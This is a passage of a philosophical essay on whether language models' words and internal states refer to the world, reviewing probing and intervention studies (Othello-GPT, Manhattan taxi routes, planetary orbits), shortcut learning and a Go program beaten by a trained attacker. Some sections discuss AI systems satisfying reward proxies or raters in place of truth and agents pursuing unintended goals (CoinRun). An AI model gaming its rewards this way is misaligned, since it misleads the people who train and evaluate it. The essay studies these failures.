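Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Putnam also noted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm"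 still referred to elms because he deferred to people who could. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone introduces a name for a person or thing, others pick it up, and a chain of use connects later speakers to its bearer. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), took externalism as their starting point for AI systems, though they thought it first had to be freed from assumptions about human speakers.

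Language models seem to fit the theory with fewer changes, according to *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but aren't about anyone. They also imagine a student called Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article that is all he knows about Peano. Luke's sentence is about Peano, although it is false because Gödel proved the result. The history of the name connects it to Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano can't make that connection, because it is true of Gödel. If a language model learns from the same article, its inputs have the same history, and Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why lack of experience should count against it when it doesn't count against Luke.

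"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" doesn't claim to prove that a model's words refer. For them to refer, the model would have to belong to a community that uses the name, and perhaps intend to use the name as others do. An elaborate intention can't be necessary, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. A minimal, implicit intention might be, and whether a language model could have one is unsettled. The paper ends with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world and learns to converse through it. Most people would probably say he can refer to the mathematician Peano. But Izzy is a human with a mind, so someone who thinks intentions matter can accept this without saying the same of a language model.

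Later work has mostly been about these intentions, as Millière and Buckner recount. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can stand in for them, because training makes it continue the patterns of use in its data. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a name mechanically. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to libraries, whose books have meaning because people wrote them. But they note that a model can also invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier speaker used that name, so the model can't have inherited what it refers to. They suggest that the model may have the necessary intentions itself, if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour.

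Even if externalism is right, it explains little about how a system succeeds. Suppose a lookup table prints "We are nearly out of cola" whenever the figure is below six. Its word "cola" has the right history, so it could refer to cola as the word on a printed sign does, but the table has no model of the stock. Similarly, Luke's reference to Peano doesn't help him in his logic class. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to fill this gap by treating reference as a *profile*, a pattern of using an expression, drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and keeping track of a topic. A model with such a profile distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas and uses the right one as the context changes. He thinks models can have a derivative kind of reference, in which people's dealings with the world shape language and training turns the resulting patterns into numerical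 relations. This explains more than externalism does about what a model can do with a name. But a profile is still a structure, so it depends on the human history behind it to escape Newman's objection.

### Whether training supplies a function

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026) applies theories like Millikan's to the model's internal states. For these states to be about the world, they must carry information about it, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the text is written by people who deal with the world. The model gets this information indirectly, as most people do when they learn about enriched uranium.

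The second is harder, because training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, and whether a prediction is right depends only on more text. Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that this could give a state the function of tracking anything else. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that it sometimes can, for instance when a model learns to predict moves in a board game by keeping track of the board. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, however, they call their argument from fine-tuning the most straightforward one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank several of a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first so that the second scores its answers highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so they argue that the states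 that survive this process have the function of tracking the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that such a history gets its link to the world from the raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry regardless of anyone's opinion, whereas a language model is rewarded for what a rater accepts. He thinks grounding consists in an organism's experience of the world, which no text can transmit, but one can take the objection seriously without accepting that view.

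The objection repeats the distance problem at the other end of the system. The rater's belief, the ranking and the second model's score all come between the truth of an answer and the change in the model. Suppose that raters judge 100 answers from memory and share a misconception about ten of them. A state that tracks the truth leads to 90 approved answers, while one that tracks what raters believe leads to 100. Training favours the second, and on Millikan's theory that state represents the raters' opinion. If the raters check every answer in a good source, both states lead to the same number of approved answers, and it is reasonable to say that truth explains the rewards. After all, a pupil learns about uranium partly by pleasing a teacher, and we don't conclude that the pupil's thoughts are about the teacher's opinions. So human feedback can supply the function Millikan's theory needs,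 but only on subjects where approval depended on the facts.

Rewarding success at a task looks more promising, since a robot either brings the requested apple or doesn't. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that a robot body is not enough to make a model's states about the world. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model divided a request into steps such as finding an apple and picking it up, and a separate controller moved the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so its states gained no new function. More recent models that control robots learn from images, movements and their results together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of these models' states persist because they help bring about the right changes in the world.

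But developers have to measure success too. If the reward depends on a camera detecting an apple in the tray, a picture of an apple might earn the same reward. For the drinks machine, a reward based on the stock report could select for states about the report. A reward based on the money customers pay is harder to earn without cans. Money is also only an indicator, but customers seldom pay for long if nothing comes out. The test is whether the system could have earned its rewards without the target. Animals that learn from rewards have the same weakness, since artificial sweetener can reward them while providing little or no energy. Evolution is a stricter test, because animals that find only sweetener starve.

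In a comment under the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how any of this differs from tuning an ordinary feedback controller, whose internal states engineers also select for guiding successful behaviour. On these theories, it may not differ in kind. A thermostat's reading can represent the room's temperature, much as Bechtel thought that the arms of Watt's governor represent its speed. But the thermostat lacks, among other things, other ways to detect the temperature and other uses for that information.

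There is also a reason not to think that content of Millikan's kind contributes to success. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On a theory that makes content depend on history, the answer must be yes, at least in principle. If a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of a trained network, the copy would run the drinks machine equally well. On Millikan's theory, its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them for anything. The copy's success would be an extraordinary accident, whereas the trained network's history explains why its states fit the world. But once either system is running, how it copes with the theft depends on what its states do now, not on how they arose.

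That requires knowing which states to look at. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, notes that several recent theories are permissive about what neural states represent but treat the states themselves as real, because researchers find the same pattern of activity in different brains. She objects that it is unclear what measure makes two patterns the same. With AI agents, it is also unclear which part of the system the state belongs to. The cola count might be in the language model's activations, in a notes file that the agent rereads every morning, or only in the loop that connects the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire their contents through different histories and roles, and that a system's contents may match no human concept. F might then stand for some condition that mattered in training and for which we have no word, rather than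 for cans or figures.

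## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Researchers have to find a network's internal state before they can decide whether it is about cans of cola or about figures in a report. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which produces the output. Because the numbers are unlabelled, researchers search them with *probes*, which read a variable from the activations, and with *interventions*, which change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes too.

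### Reading and changing activations

Suppose researchers want to know whether the agent that runs the drinks machine keeps track of when the cola is low. They record one layer's activations, *x*, and count the cans on thousands of mornings. Then they fit a *linear probe*, which consists of weights *w* and a constant *b* chosen so that *w*·*x* + *b* is positive when there are fewer than six cans and negative otherwise. If the probe is also correct on mornings that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about the stock.

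That is weak evidence that the agent represents the stock, because it may never use the information. A plane's flight recorder stores the plane's height but has no part in flying it. The probe may also be calculating the stock itself. If the agent's input lists every delivery and sale, an elaborate enough probe could do this from a bare copy of the input. As Richens and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. Researchers can partly check this by fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does just as well there, it has not found anything that the trained network learned.

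An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information. The researchers could shift *x* in the direction that changes the probe's output to low stock, then check whether the agent orders more cola. If it does, and random shifts of the same size have no such effect, the state guides behaviour as a representation of low stock would. It could still be a representation of the figure in the report, because a low figure and an empty shelf call for the same order.

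Richens and colleagues have a different worry, that testing for a model by intervention may be circular. An intervention supports the claim that an agent has a model only if the agent then acts sensibly for the altered situation, and they argue that assuming it will adapt in this way is tantamount to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning is fair when the agent fails to adapt. An agent may represent low stock and still order the wrong thing because it plans badly, so concluding that it has no model takes good planning for granted. But experimenters don't have to assume that the agent will adapt. They can predict which order should follow and check whether it does. If the prediction could easily have been false, its success is evidence that the agent has a model.

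### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and whether a move is legal can depend on a disc at the far side of the board.

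In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any depiction of the board. The model started with no information about which squares were neighbours, because squares such as B4 and C4 were just separate words in its 60-word vocabulary. One version was trained on 20 million games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

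On games not used in training, the first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate was only 0.02%.

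*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain how researchers probe a network and intervene on it. A crow outside a window overhears many games without seeing the board, then begins to call out moves that are nearly always legal. Outside, you find a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches the position in your current game. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe. Swapping one seed for another and listening for a change in the crow's calls would be an intervention.

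Li and colleagues' probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the network trained on random games, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. But a probe with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time, so the probe wasn't just calculating the board from the moves by itself.

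To change a single disc in the network's activations, they repeatedly applied the formula

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted, and *α* sets the size of each step. Each step moves the activations in the direction that most reduces *L*. They had to do this in several consecutive layers, because the layer after a changed one sometimes restored the original disc, presumably from the list of moves. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted an error for each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted.

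In 1,000 cases where a legal game could lead to the altered board, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its output. In another 1,000 cases where no legal game could lead to the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorized its answers for the second set of boards from training games. These results are much stronger evidence than the probes alone provide.

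The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled each disc black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg studied the same network and found that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network's activations followed this distinction, which suits the task better because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

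*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar. The models reached accuracies of up to 99% in what the paper called unsupervised grounding.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) interprets Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. That seems right if "the board" means a position in the game. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical discs for the network's states to represent. The states guide the choice of moves and are sometimes wrong, so they do seem to represent positions. But Othello is a poor test of whether a network models more than its readings. The list of moves completely determines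 the position, so nothing can go missing from the board unrecorded, unlike the three cans that went missing from the drinks machine.

### A street map of Manhattan

High scores for legal moves can be misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold a thousand. Players may choose any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible many moves later.

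They therefore tested whole sequences. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the origin and destination, then a compass direction such as "N" or "SW" for each turn. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks.

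All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time in the first network and 99% in the third.

But if two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. On a test of this, with 1 as a perfect score, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes, they had to add streets that ran east but were labelled north-west, and flyovers over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so random errors alone could not explain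 the result.

The networks produced fewer valid routes when forced to take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, the experimenters replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% without detours to 66% at a probability of 1%, and to 6% at 10%. The network trained on random walks was much less affected and still produced valid routes 51% of the time at a probability of 75%.

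Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a coherent map inside the best of the three networks, although these results had seemed to show that even that network had none. They could recognise 99.6% of the intersections from its activations at least 90% of the time. Using a probe, they could also predict which intersection a legal turn leads to in 89.2% of cases, including for intersections they had not used to fit the probe. When they replaced the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination, the network produced the turn that would reach the destination from that intersection in 93% of 200 cases. With the pattern for a random intersection it did so in 8%, and without any change it never did.

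The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became bad at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map implied by the routes to the network misidentifying its current intersection. The network represents each intersection by a direction in its 1,600-dimensional activation space. About 4,500 of these directions lie in a small part of that space, so they overlap. If the signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, an intersection whose direction lies at an angle *θ* to it receives a signal of *s* cos *θ*. The average angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, and a neighbour at that angle receives about 0.67*s*. Noise equal to a third of *s* is then enough to make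 the wrong intersection's signal stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that intersection.

This happens mostly on unusual rides. The rides that produced the strange map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has been travelling for a long time and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Detours also weaken the signal, because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination.

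As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move. The share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, so most of those errors seem to come from losing track of location. The share of successful rides with detours rose only from 63% to 72%. About three quarters of the failures remained, so the explanation is incomplete, at least for detours. Still, a network's errors can come from applying a good model to the wrong place. The crew of Flight 6231 made a similar mistake when they applied what they knew about fast flight to a plane that was stalling.

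In the two networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably recognise only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections. (Vafa and colleagues' figure of 91% is a share of moments along the routes, so busy intersections count for much more in it.) Both networks had a working compass. So the network that found the shortest route 97% of the time apparently did it without a good map. The network with the good map was trained on random walks, which take a taxi into every kind of street and out again, so it had to learn to handle far more situations. We would expect this result if narrow success needs much less of a model than general success does.

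### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts planetary motion acquires Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by describing them as ellipses. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's description did not cover, so a network that has acquired the law should learn related tasks more easily than one that has not.

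They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were excellent, with an *R*² above 0.9999, which means that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its answers. For five different samples of solar systems they got five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and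 velocities led the program to the correct law every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network could not have worked out the size of the force without knowing the planet's mass. A planet's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, and the simulated planets did not affect one another, so the positions contain almost no information about mass. But the network could have learned that the force falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form. It modeled the positions it was given very well but apparently had no general model of what moves the planets.

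*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn a Newtonian model if their designers build in a few general assumptions. In the 2025 experiment, the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn that symbol 3,000 is next to symbol 3,001. The 2026 study instead represented coordinates as continuous values. It also limited how many past positions the network could use, and found that this limit determines which kind of model the network learns.

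There is a simple reason why that limit should matter. If *x*ₜ is a planet's position relative to the sun at time *t*, and the time between observations, Δ*t*, is short, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(*x*ₜ)Δ*t*²

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes at that position. A network that sees only the last two positions has to learn *a*, which contains the law of gravitation. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue along the curve. Both methods predict the readings well, so good predictions alone don't determine which of the two a network will learn. The designers' assumptions did not include the law itself, but they did favour networks that would find it.

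### Many local rules

A network may also get most answers right by combining many rules that each cover only some cases. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), found this in language models that do arithmetic. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one rule might make answers between 150 and 160 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 8. Only 158 fits both. This is very different from the column-by-column subtraction that children learn at school.

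Another 2024 analysis, by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and several colleagues, found a similar "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT. One such heuristic might mark B4 and C4 as captured whenever a disc lands on A4 and both squares are occupied. This is often right, but not when the player has no disc further along the row to trap them.

Vafa and colleagues cite both findings as evidence that networks rely on heuristics instead of a coherent world model. But the rules describe how a network works out the state of the board, and the network may still represent that state. If a pilot estimated his altitude from a dozen rules of thumb, his estimate would still be about his altitude. The rules do give a reason to expect errors in unusual positions, where few of them apply or several conflict.

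The 2025 experiments also suggest that a network may keep only as much of the board as it needs. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. In another test, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a small sample, and checked whether they predicted the same label for different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so learning to play legal moves had not made the transformer more likely to treat these games alike in a new task.

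This is a limit on what Othello networks learn, but it doesn't invalidate the intervention results. A network can use a board representation to choose moves and still fail to use it for an arbitrary new task. A network that tends to group positions by their legal moves may also still be able to tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network with the good map. For 91% of intersections, the activation pattern was most similar to the average pattern for intersections with the same legal turns. The grouping is useful because when the network mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn is usually still legal.

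### Matching words with pictures

Newman's objection was that structure alone can fit almost anything. Researchers can test how far this is true of trained networks by trying to match the states of a network trained on text with those of a network trained on images, without being told which word goes with which picture. They measure the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between the text network's states for each pair of words, and the distance *d*′ between the image network's states for each pair of categories. Then they look for the pairing *π* of words with categories that minimises

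Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*′_π(i)π(j))²

summed over all pairs. Suppose that the words "cat" and "dog" are 2 units apart and that both are 9 units from "lorry". If the pictures show the same pattern, one can identify the lorries, but swapping the cats and the dogs would fit equally well. Adding wolves, 1 unit from dogs and 3 from cats, makes the right pairing the only one that fits. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, so finding the right one by luck is very unlikely.

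Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried this in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). They succeeded for many small sets of categories, especially sets chosen because the two kinds of network arranged them similarly. The resemblance is weaker over larger and more varied collections. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues measured how often a picture and its caption have the same nearest neighbours in an image network and a language model. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Two text networks are much easier to match. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between the states of different text networks without paired examples, and in the best cases matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts without a mistake.

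The structure that a network learns from text therefore narrows down what its states could stand for, sometimes to one candidate from a short list. This is a good answer to the version of the objection that says the states might as well stand for teapots and shoes. But somebody has to supply the list, and the match is between words and pictures. A picture of a cat is itself an indicator of cats, so the match only links one indicator to another. Only the researchers use the match, and nothing in the text network depends on it.

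### Stand-ins for concepts

The philosopher Florian Boge has suggested a position between "the network has concepts" and "the network only has statistics". His paper *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) defines a *functional concept proxy* as something that plays all the causal roles of a concept in one set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set. ("Proxy" here means a stand-in for a concept, not an indicator that a system uses in place of its target.) The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has such a stand-in for the concept "person", but only because its designers built it in, whereas deep neural networks can develop their own.

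One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures. David Bau and colleagues (2018) identified units in it whose activity correlated with the presence of trees. When they set these units to zero, the pictures contained fewer trees. In this task the units do what a painter's concept of a tree does. But other units produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges, and Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that a person who knows what a bed is would never learn that such smudges belong with beds. He concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels, and that the patterns inside it have no content.

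The smudges are not a very convincing reason, because someone who had only ever seen bedrooms on a faulty screen might well think smudges belonged in them and still have a concept of a bed. Boge's better reason is that concepts are flexible. We can connect a concept with others as we learn, and use it for tasks unrelated to how we acquired it. The network that predicted orbits could not do this with whatever it had learned about the planets. The taxi network's patterns for intersections also fit his definition, because they guide the taxi on familiar kinds of ride but fail on long ones.

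But a network that fails outside some set of tasks can still represent something within it. Someone who follows Shea could say that the taxi network's patterns represent intersections, because the network exploits their correspondence to the streets, and still agree with Boge that the patterns are not full concepts. People's concepts also fail in some tasks, so the difference may be one of degree.

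Boge also worries that a network could develop a stand-in for a feature that people have no concept of. Scientists might then get accurate predictions from the network without understanding why they are accurate. A probe would be little help, because researchers have to choose which feature to test for. If they search the drinks-machine agent for a count of cans and find none, the agent may still be tracking something about the stock that nobody has thought to label.

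## Experiments that separate an indicator from its target

An alternative to searching a network's activations is to change its surroundings so that an indicator and its target no longer agree, and see which one the system follows. Suppose the agent that runs the drinks machine has worked for 1,000 mornings, and the stock report matched the shelf on 995 of them. On those mornings, an agent that follows the report would place the same orders as one that follows the number of cans on the shelf. Their orders could differ only on the other five mornings, so the agent that follows the report still gets at least 99.5% of its orders right.

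Testing the system on new mornings has the same weakness if the report still nearly always matches the shelf. Nai Ding, a researcher at Zhejiang University, made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* by describing a student who has prepared so much for an exam that he can guess answers without understanding the material. If the same tricks work on both the practice questions and the exam, he will score higher than his ability warrants.

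An unrecorded theft, like that of the three cans, makes the report differ from what is on the shelf. But it is a fair test only if the agent has some way to discover the theft, such as a photograph. Otherwise even an agent with a good model of the stock would place the wrong order.

### A horse that answered questions

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to read, spell and do sums. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer by tapping a forefoot. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse in 1904 and published his counts in *Clever Hans*.

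Usually the questioner knew the answer, so Hans could have been responding to the question or to the questioner. Pfungst separated the two by showing Hans cards with numbers that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, and in 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When they repeated the same sums and the questioner knew each total, he got 29 out of 31. The comparison was fair because Hans had the same information about the question both times.

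The results showed that Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but not how he got it from them. Pfungst therefore fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. An earlier attempt had used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of those 39, so anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

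Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and when the taps reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

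Hans therefore needed no representation of the number. He started tapping when the questioner's head went down and stopped when it came up, and Pfungst concluded that he never knew in advance which tap would be the last. The head movement was a reliable indicator of the right answer as long as the questioner knew the answer. Hans responded to movements up to three and a half metres away that most onlookers never noticed.

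The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls like these and that AI researchers have not generally adopted them.

### Hospitals and coins

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but for only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. So the hospital an X-ray came from was an indicator of pneumonia. Networks trained to identify the hospital from the image were right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

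Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia networks by the chance that they rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. If a pair from the same hospital counts as half right, the program's score is

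0.91 × 0.80 + ½(0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

This agrees with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals. But when each hospital was tested separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, but that figure is uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

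X-rays from different hospitals also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They chose 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. When one rate was roughly ten times the other, its score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The networks also learned something about the lungs, since even the one trained on the original mixture did much better than chance in Indiana.

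Later networks had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found in 2020 that networks trained to detect COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2021, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* removed many known differences between image sources, such as by cropping images to the lungs, but the networks still found others. It suggested these might include how very ill patients lie for an X-ray and the signature of a machine used only on a COVID-19 ward. Medical models trained since then on more varied images may do better, but a high score on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data wouldn't show that.

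In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they hadn't lost their skill at the game.

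Training had rewarded the agents for reaching the coin, but it had equally rewarded them for reaching the end of the level. The end is as much a part of the game as the coin, so an agent that heads for it could have a good model of the level. The experiment shows that the agents pursued something other than what their designers wanted, but this does not mean they represented nothing beyond the pixels on the screen. They were small networks trained for one game and received no instructions. A newer system that accepts instructions could be told to get the coin, which would remove the ambiguity if the system follows the instruction.

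### A model of people's choices

The question about Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, was whether it follows its instructions. They trained an existing model, Llama, on the records of 160 psychological experiments to predict what participants chose. Centaur often predicted these choices better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, and it generalised to participants and tasks outside its training data.

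Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur got its results partly from patterns in the answers. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from points which trees grow best in each. Centaur normally receives the instructions, followed by a record of each tree, the button the person pressed and the points earned. Liu and Ding removed the instructions and kept the record. In another condition, they removed everything except the letters of the buttons. In a third, they kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. (Live Science described this order as "Please choose option A", which is not what the paper used.)

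Liu and Ding tried this on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. The score for each choice was −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the button the person pressed, so lower is better. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, and a guess between two buttons scores 0.69. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false ones. With only the letters, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

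The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions. In the tree task, a participant's record will normally include presses of both buttons, so a careful reader would conclude that this person had not been told to press J and would keep predicting from the record. The condition with only letters is more convincing. Its input didn't mention trees or points, so Centaur must have used patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. Centaur could therefore beat the psychologists' models on those two tasks without understanding either task.

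But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it did use some of what the text contains. Liu and Ding accepted that it remains sensitive to context, and said that their result does not invalidate the general approach. According to Science (2025), other critics objected that it could recall more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times, although some of them valued the collection of experiments behind it. A newer model trained to follow instructions might obey the order to output J, but that would only be evidence that it can follow an order, not that it chooses trees for the reasons people do.

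### Go programs that lose to bad players

In these experiments, the researchers already suspected which indicator the system relied on. Researchers without such a suspicion can train a second system to search for cases where the first fails. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses both to explore possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

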